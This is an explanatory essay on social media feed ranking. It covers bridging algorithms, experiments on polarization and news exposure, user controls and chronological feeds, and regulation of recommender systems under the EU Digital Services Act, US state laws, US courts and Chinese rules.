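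Here μ is how readily people rate notes as helpful in general, and i(u) is how generous this rater is. The last term is large when the rater's viewpoint, f(u), matches the note's, f(n). The remaining term, i(n), is the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity don't explain, and the system scores the note by this term alone. Matrix factorisation infers the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to label raters as left or right.

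Suppose the first two posts in the table were notes, and the raters were equally generous. Let μ be 0.40 and f(u) be +1 for supporters of the charge and −1 for opponents. An i(n) of 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.40 fit the attack's ratings, since 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.90 for supporters and 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.10 for opponents. An i(n) of 0.20 and a viewpoint of 0.05 fit the explanation's ratings. The explanation again scores higher, but by less than under max-min agreement, which penalizes one-sided posts more.

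In Twitter's surveys, notes chosen this way did better than notes chosen by average rating, both at informing readers and at seeming helpful to people of different politics. Twitter users who saw the notes were also less likely to reshare the posts. But a note only has to correct or explain one post, and both sides can often check whether it does. Ranking a whole feed is harder. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, cites an internal Facebook study of comments from 2020. Comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

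Showing people more posts from the other side differs from bridging, and Ovadya and Thorburn cite research suggesting that such exposure can make relations worse. The two are easy to confuse. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists the video service Dailymotion as an example of bridging, although its recommender looks for videos that express a strong or different opinion on a familiar topic. Sparkable, a non-profit network also listed, fits the definition better because it promotes posts that get high ratings from users who have disagreed before.

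### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a six-month browser experiment by Stray and colleagues, compared five alternative rankings with those of Facebook, Reddit and X. It included 9,386 people and took place around the 2024 US election. Other research teams had proposed three of the five alternatives in a competition.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Affective polarization |
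|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that express compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | No significant change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | No significant change |
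| Add News | Adds news on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point thermometer. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own, which not everyone would count as an improvement. The effect is small given how much the feed changed. The two rankings that only reordered posts moved each post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

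The Diverse Approval ranking is the closest to max-min agreement. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each post from 1 to 5 for its value to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 on both scores, and the ranking favoured posts whose lower score was high. The researchers didn't systematically check these scores against the views of real Republicans and Democrats. On its own, this ranking had no significant effect on polarization, so the experiment is better evidence for changing the tone and sources of a feed than for ranking by approval from both sides. However, all five estimates were in the same direction, and with about 1,400 people per ranking, the differences between them may be due to chance.

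On average, participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier feed doesn't always reduce engagement. The rise on X is surprising, because one would expect people to use a platform less when its feed departs from a ranking tuned for engagement. Diverse Approval, however, significantly reduced time on X. The extension recorded only computer use, so it could have missed people switching to or from their phones.

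Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations (SD) on an index that included whether they had learned something useful and whether they had seen anything bad for the world. The decline was largest with Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD). The researchers don't know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones people valued. Moving bridging posts up and toxic posts down reduced polarization about as much as Add News did without significantly lowering scores on this index, which makes it the most promising of the five.

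The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much the other party supports such violence. News knowledge didn't improve, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Because the extension worked only on computers, the researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media reading on one. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the average describes Democrats better than Republicans. Still, the result is similar in size to the effect Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down on X.

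### Nudging viewers and nudging the algorithm

Add News put news straight into people's feeds. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, instead changed what YouTube's algorithm learned about its viewers. They recruited 2,142 Americans who often used YouTube between November 2022 and January 2023, and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos.

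For one group, a browser extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube added it to the person's viewing history. The videos came from 39 reliable outlets. A quarter of the videos were from outlets on the left, half from the centre and a quarter from the right. A second group saw a banner on YouTube about the benefits of news, with a button that led to the site's news section. A third group's YouTube was unchanged. The nudges ran for two weeks, after a week in which the extension only recorded what people watched.

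| Group | News among recommended videos, before → during | News among watched videos, before → during |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm nudged | 7.9% → 16.4% | 4.5% → 18.7% |
| Viewers nudged | 8.9% → 7.7% | 4.2% → 4.3% |
| No nudge | 8.3% → 7.7% | 4.2% → 3.6% |

The banner had no significant effect, but nudging the algorithm with hidden videos led people to watch about one more news video on each day they used YouTube. In the week after the hidden videos stopped, news still made up 19.0% of their recommendations and 8.7% of what they watched, about twice the original share. A brief intervention can therefore keep changing a feed after it ends, as happened when a Chinese app's sleep-reminder campaign backfired.

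The banner may have failed because it told people something they already believed. Before the experiment, participants rated their agreement that news matters to them and to society at 4.05 out of 5 on average. Only 12.7% of those who got the banner clicked its button. People apparently watched little news because YouTube rarely showed it to them.

Adding balanced news made both the recommendations and what people watched less one-sided, especially for conservatives. But people generally picked videos closer to their own politics than the average recommended video. Neither nudge reduced YouTube use.

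Watching more news had no detectable effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms. This part of the study is weaker than the rest because Yu and colleagues related people's attitudes to how much news they had watched, which depended partly on their own choices, instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups directly. Two weeks may also be too short for such effects to appear.

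### Asking users what they want

The two experiments started from the researchers' views of what people should see, but a platform can also ask its users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues found that people did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose for them, so their answers can correct errors in a ranking based on engagement. Nobody would fill in a survey about every post, so companies ask a small random sample of users, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score.

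Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used surveys about individual posts. But predictions of people's survey answers are rough. At one company, they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, and so accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. Most people give a post 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked if it was "worth your time", and they answer differently when asked if they like a post than when asked if it is good for the world.

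Even rough predictions can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added a prediction of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The choice of question determines whose aims a survey serves. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a short-video ranking that uses predicted survey answers. The question was "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta reports that the change led to more recommendations of niche, high-quality videos and increased satisfaction, engagement and retention.

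Other researchers at Meta tested a survey question closer to the company's own interests. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, were better than likes or other survey questions at predicting whether people would return the next day. Adding predicted answers to the ranking improved retention, engagement and content quality in a 14-day test. But a survey doesn't by itself make a ranking follow the preferences people would endorse, since a gambler who is trying to stop could truthfully answer "very likely" about a betting clip.

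Changes that improve quality can reduce use at first but increase it in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's decision to demote "trashy" videos. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality measures for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for a week or two, so they may reject changes that would have benefited both them and their users.

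Broad attitudes are much harder to shift. According to the workshop's participants, changes to ranking typically affect measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Narrower aims are more realistic. One platform said it was possible to reduce unwanted contact between teenagers and strangers, but quite difficult to make people happier in general.

### Controls that few people use

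Another approach is to leave the decision to users, who on many services can block accounts, mute topics, reset their recommendations or switch to a chronological feed. But most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users use any control over ranking other than following accounts. One had increased that share as much as tenfold by making the controls easier to find and prompting people to use them.

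Default settings strongly affect how many people use a control. A 2021 Meta document, quoted in a court case, reported on an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, but 35% kept it on when it was the default. A control that almost nobody turns on may therefore still suit many people as a default.

Even a rarely used control can improve other people's feeds. When Facebook trained its ranking on small signs of dislike, such as clicks on the cross that hides a post, the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts fell by 8 to 10%. But some people report or hide posts to harm an opponent, so platforms have to limit how much any one user's complaints count.

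Cunningham and colleagues give no separate figures for resets or topic settings. A reset erases the history behind the recommendations, which should help when the system has inferred someone's tastes wrongly or those tastes have changed. It probably helps less if someone keeps watching things they would rather avoid, because the system immediately starts learning from their viewing again. When Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button, an unwanted subject often came back as soon as the account watched it again.

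Chronological feeds are more popular in polls than in practice. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that in 2026 Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%. Yet a 2022 study estimated that only between 1 and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Defaults probably explain much of the gap, and some people may like the idea of a chronological feed more than using one.

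The heaviest users leaned the other way, with 44% preferring algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. The poll can't show whether people spend more time on an algorithmic feed because they like it or come to like it by using it. Either way, a company that judges its feed by total time spent gives these users' preferences more weight than a poll does.

Platforms have a strong commercial reason not to make the chronological feed the default. Several told the workshop that users they had kept on such feeds for months or years spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to stay. At Twitter, people in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The share of those posts that Twitter classed as "marginally abusive" was also about 8% higher, because the algorithmic feed filtered out some abusive posts. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer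 a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but users who choose one may lose some of this filtering.

People may also have specific complaints that a choice between two feeds can't address. In another YouGov poll, the ability to block or mute other users was Americans' top choice for controlling what they see online, although only 19% ranked it first.

### Whether the remedies are also steering

A feed designed to make people like their political opponents more is an attempt to change how they feel. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the objection that bridging tries to influence a whole population and may not respect people's freedom to form their own attitudes. The YouTube experiment makes this worry more concrete, because viewers ignored a visible nudge but responded to a hidden one. Its participants had agreed to be in a study, but a platform might make the same change without asking anyone.

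The aim itself is also disputed. Some people think that destructive conflict can drive social change and that certain divides should not be bridged. Campaigners for an unpopular minority may have to annoy both sides before they persuade either, and ranking by max-min agreement would push their posts down in the meantime. It could also reward a prejudice that left and right share. Even the choice of measure involves a judgement. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for political violence, so whether it counts as progress depends on which outcome matters more.

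The usual reply is that no ranking is neutral, not even a chronological one. Yu and colleagues compare giving people whatever they click on to serving them ice cream for breakfast because they want it. They argue that offering news alongside other content is more responsible, as long as the platform doesn't ban or demote that content.

This is a good argument against treating the present feed as the natural state of things, but it doesn't justify any particular replacement. Setting out to influence people is also different from influencing them as a side effect. A company that has learned how to reduce hostility towards a party has also learned much about how to increase it, and Ovadya and Thorburn accept that the technology could serve either purpose.

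It is better to let someone other than the designer choose what the ranking aims for. If users choose, the ranking can't easily override their wishes, but most will keep the default, so someone still has to set it. A platform could reduce the problem by asking each new user to choose between feeds, with none selected in advance.

If platforms choose the ranking's aims, they can change everyone's feed and measure the results, but they are likely to prefer aims that also keep people coming back. Ovadya and Thorburn expect bridging to be hardest to sustain when platforms compete for attention and easiest under a monopoly, where one company would make the decision.

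Third parties could also offer rankings, as they already do on Bluesky. A newspaper or a charity, for example, could publish a feed with a stated purpose. Each feed would affect only the people who chose it, so this arrangement addresses the objection about consent better than the others do. But the people most hostile to the other side may be the least likely to choose a bridging feed, and a partisan group could offer them a feed that made them angrier.

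## Limiting the influence through law

Most users keep the default feed, and platforms have a commercial reason to choose the default that keeps people on the platform longest. Several governments have therefore passed laws on how platforms select what to show in feeds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to explain their recommender systems, assess the risks and offer an alternative. It also gives researchers a way to get platforms' data.

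### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 27 requires all online platforms except those run by small companies to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems "in plain and intelligible language" (Prighter, *Recommender system transparency*) and to state which criteria matter most. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time.

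A company can probably comply with the law by describing its algorithm in a few general sentences. If TikTok tells a user that it recommends videos based on what she watches and likes, she still won't know why she keeps seeing videos about dieting. X has published far more than the law requires, including its algorithm's weights, but outsiders still can't work out from them how widely a post will spread.

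Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, and could change how they rank content. Article 34 requires companies to assess whether the design of their recommender systems contributes to "systemic risks". These include "actual or foreseeable" harm to elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, according to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. Article 35 requires companies to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

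However, the company writes the first assessment of its own product. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) examines TikTok's report for 2025. TikTok acknowledged that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that watching many similar videos may harm them even if each video follows the rules. It rated a broad category of such risks medium-high without its safeguards and medium with them. To support the lower rating, it cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard, "dispersion", spaces out similar videos that break no rule, so the number of removals can't show whether dispersion works.

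Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This option doesn't have to be chronological. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it said users would see videos popular in their area and around the world. A popularity list removes personal targeting but favours hits, and in the Netflix simulation such a list concentrated viewing far more than the personalised system did.

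Companies can also make it inconvenient to use a feed that isn't based on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep the feed they had chosen, because the apps kept returning them to the one based on profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case.

Amazon tried to escape Article 38 by challenging its classification as a very large platform. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the duties on such platforms interfere with the freedom to run a business, since they can be expensive and technically difficult to meet, but it dismissed the challenge.

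### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, issued its first findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not properly assessed the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender system might cause. It had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. Users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools, and its parental controls required time and skill from parents.

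The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), and promised to challenge them.

On 10 July the Commission reached similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. It asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", as the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) reports. Meta replied that the findings left out its accounts for teenagers, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day, according to Taha's *EU threatens Meta with hefty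 fine over 'addictive design'* (2026). A separate investigation into whether Meta's recommendations create "rabbit holes" was still open in July.

The third case, announced on 6 November, concerns the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how TikTok recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's preliminary finding is that TikTok neither properly assessed this "rabbit hole effect" nor did enough to reduce it. Pressing "not interested" might not change the feed, because the system prioritised viewing time.

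TikTok should rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve its controls and test its algorithm regularly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see.

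Officials spent two and a half years developing their methods for this investigation. They obtained internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos, helped by mental-health professionals and specialists in system design (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026). They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules to test whether repetition alone could do harm. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly seen unwanted subjects return to their test accounts.

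All three sets of findings are preliminary, and the companies can inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the maximum for Meta at about $12 billion. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, doesn't publish its turnover, but 6% of its reported 2025 target of $186 billion would be about $11 billion.

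Final decisions may take a long time. In an earlier case against X, the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, it would decide the three cases in July 2027, December 2027 and April 2028, not counting any appeals.

The companies can also settle by promising changes that the Commission makes binding. Meta did this in another case on 30 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. But those commitments concern how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions, and do not affect how Meta ranks content.

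### Children's feeds in the United States

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for people under 18. The laws define these broadly as feeds that select or order other users' posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as for accounts the user has chosen to follow. A company can show a minor such a feed only if a parent consents.

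New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025. Until January 2027, California's law applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor. From then on, companies must take reasonable steps to determine users' ages.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the restriction on feeds. It held that whether a personalised feed counts as expression depends on how each platform's algorithm works, so a trade association could not argue the point for all its members. The court did block a rule that would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok then filed their own challenges.

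These laws differ from the EU's mainly in what happens to people who do nothing.

| Law | Who it covers | Feed without any action | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | All users of the largest platforms | Usually personalised | A feed without profiling |
| New York and California | Minors | Not personalised | A personalised feed, if a parent consents |
| China | All users | Usually personalised | Switching personalisation off |

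The difference between a default setting and an opt-in one could be large, since far more people kept Meta's option to hide like counts when it was the default than turned it on themselves.

### Whether a recommendation is speech

American courts are also deciding whether the Constitution lets states regulate how platforms rank content and whether users can sue companies over those rankings. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms moderate content. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. But it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

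Real feeds combine a company's own standards with predictions of what users will engage with. Facebook, for example, applies its standards when it demotes misinformation, but it also predicts what each user will click on. The company's claim that its ranking expresses a view may weaken as the ranking gets closer to purely predicting engagement.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court did not decide whether this protection covers recommendations. Lower courts have since reached different conclusions. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit allowed the claim to proceed because it considered the recommendation TikTok's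 own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in a racist attack argued that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit rejected the claim, reasoning that arranging other people's posts is part of a publisher's work.

Companies claim recommendations as their own speech when a state regulates them but as other people's speech when a victim sues, which can seem inconsistent. They respond that choosing what to publish is expression, and that Congress passed Section 230 to protect publishers' choices. The Third Circuit did not accept this argument, so a company's liability may depend on where the case is heard.

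Plaintiffs have partly avoided the problem by suing over a product's design instead of particular posts. Taha notes that 29 state attorneys general claim Facebook and Instagram are addictive to children, and that Meta failed to get those claims thrown out in June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) adds that US courts had recently found Meta liable for addictive design.

### China's off switch

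Users in China have had a general right to turn off recommendations since March 2022, when the *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation* took effect. Article 17 requires companies to offer either an option that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. If a user switches it off, the company must stop using it immediately. Users can also choose or delete the labels the system has attached to them, which should help someone whose interests have changed. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

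The same rules also require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy" (Article 6), and to display suitable content prominently, such as on the first screen and in lists of trending searches (Article 11). Users can therefore turn off personalized recommendations, but they can't opt out of the content the state wants promoted.

### How much an off switch can undo

The 2023 experiment on X suggests that a right to a chronological feed would do little to reverse past influence, probably in part because long-time users still follow accounts the algorithm introduced them to. A law could go further by requiring platforms to label the accounts a user followed through a recommendation and offer to remove them all at once. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would accept the offer or whether removing the accounts would change what they think.

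Letting people turn the algorithm off could still limit its future influence. Turning it on did shift opinions in that experiment, so having it off by default from the start may do more than offering an option that people discover years later. This favours the approach of New York and California. But the participants were adults and the effect was on political opinions, while the state laws aim to protect children's sleep and mental health. A chronological feed also has drawbacks, such as showing more posts from untrustworthy sources.

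The Commission's demand that TikTok ignore viewing time fits the evidence better. In the audit by Jamie and colleagues, accounts that lingered on mental-health videos saw about four times as many of them as accounts that skipped them. Without viewing time, TikTok would have had much less information to tell those accounts apart. It could still use likes, searches and shares, which might cause other problems if they became more important. On X, for example, replies seem to have been the signal that promoted arguments.

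In September 2026 the Commission proposed a further law, the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Many platforms already use surveys about individual posts, so unless the final text sets a minimum weight for signals other than engagement, a company might comply by giving predicted survey answers a tiny weight in an otherwise unchanged ranking.

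A legal change would also affect creators. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to recommend videos in the EU but not elsewhere, researchers could test whether European creators changed what they made.

### Whether a regulator can prove harm

It is fairly easy to show that a feed repeats a subject, but much harder to show that the repetition made somebody ill, because people who already feel unwell may watch more videos about illness. Showing people fewer upsetting posts also won't necessarily help them. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose.

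The Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem because Article 34 covers foreseeable as well as actual harm. The Commission can base a case on a company's failure to assess or reduce a risk, without showing that a particular ranking made a particular teenager ill. By contrast, someone who sues for compensation in an American court generally has to link the product to their own injury.

Suppose 4 in 100 teenagers would develop an eating disorder without a personalised feed, and 5 in 100 do so with one. These numbers are invented. The feed is then responsible for:

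(5 − 4) / 5 = 20% of the cases

If nothing else distinguishes the cases, there is only about a one in five chance that the feed caused any given teenager's illness. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not could therefore reject every claim, even though the feed harmed 10,000 people in a population of a million. A regulator can act on the total harm instead of judging each case separately.

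But a regulator still needs evidence that the rate went from 4 to 5, and the best source is usually the company. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, concerning Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in 2022 at age 16. TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing such a group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. Surveying both groups could also show whether the changes affected mental health on average, but not whether they would have saved Nasca.

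The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. This is understandable, but it means outside researchers can't yet check how well the 20,000 videos support its conclusions.

### Vague duties and specific demands

European law allows an authority to punish a company only if the rule was clear enough for the company to know what it had to do. *Press-Release Governance* argues that the cases on addictive design may fail this test. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or ranking for engagement, so Meta could argue that it couldn't have known it had to turn autoplay off. The Commission could have issued guidelines on such risks first, as it did for the protection of minors. Verfassungsblog therefore describes the findings partly as an opening offer in a negotiation over voluntary changes.

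Supporters of the law can reply that a list of banned features would soon be outdated, and that companies know their own products best. TikTok had also identified some of the risks in its own reports, so it can hardly claim they were unforeseeable. This answers the complaint about the risk better than the one about the remedy, since a company may know that repetition can be harmful without knowing that the law requires it to stop counting viewing time. Guidelines or a more specific law would solve this, and the KIDS Act would be a step in that direction for children.

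### Who decides what people see

Officials stress that the TikTok case is not about removing content, but they want people to see less of some lawful videos, and a video that the feed stops recommending loses most of its audience. A teenager's account of recovering from depression may count as part of a harmful series. In the audit by Jamie and colleagues, some accounts got more supportive videos than harmful ones, so a rule that reduced all videos on the subject would also cut the supportive ones.

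It therefore matters whether a law regulates the signals an algorithm uses or the subjects it recommends. A rule against using viewing time applies equally to videos about dieting, football and the government, and a working "not interested" button leaves the choice of subject to the user. But dispersion, which spaces out videos on certain subjects, requires someone to list those subjects. TikTok makes that list now, but a regulator that can fine TikTok for an ineffective list has some influence over what goes on it.

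A law that limits the influence of algorithms can also give the government influence over what people see. In China, a single regulation protects users from manipulation and promotes the state's preferred messages. The EU has safeguards that China lacks, including independent courts that can overturn the European Commission's decisions. But the Commission investigates, brings the case and decides it, and the courts may take years to correct a mistake. In the meantime, a company facing a fine of billions may find it cheaper to demote a controversial subject than to defend it.

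If ranking is left to companies, Meta or X decides what hundreds of millions of people see, usually without publishing its reasons or test results. A law that requires a working off switch for the ranking and a dated public record of changes to it would limit that power without giving officials a say over which subjects people see. It would do less for people who never use the switch.
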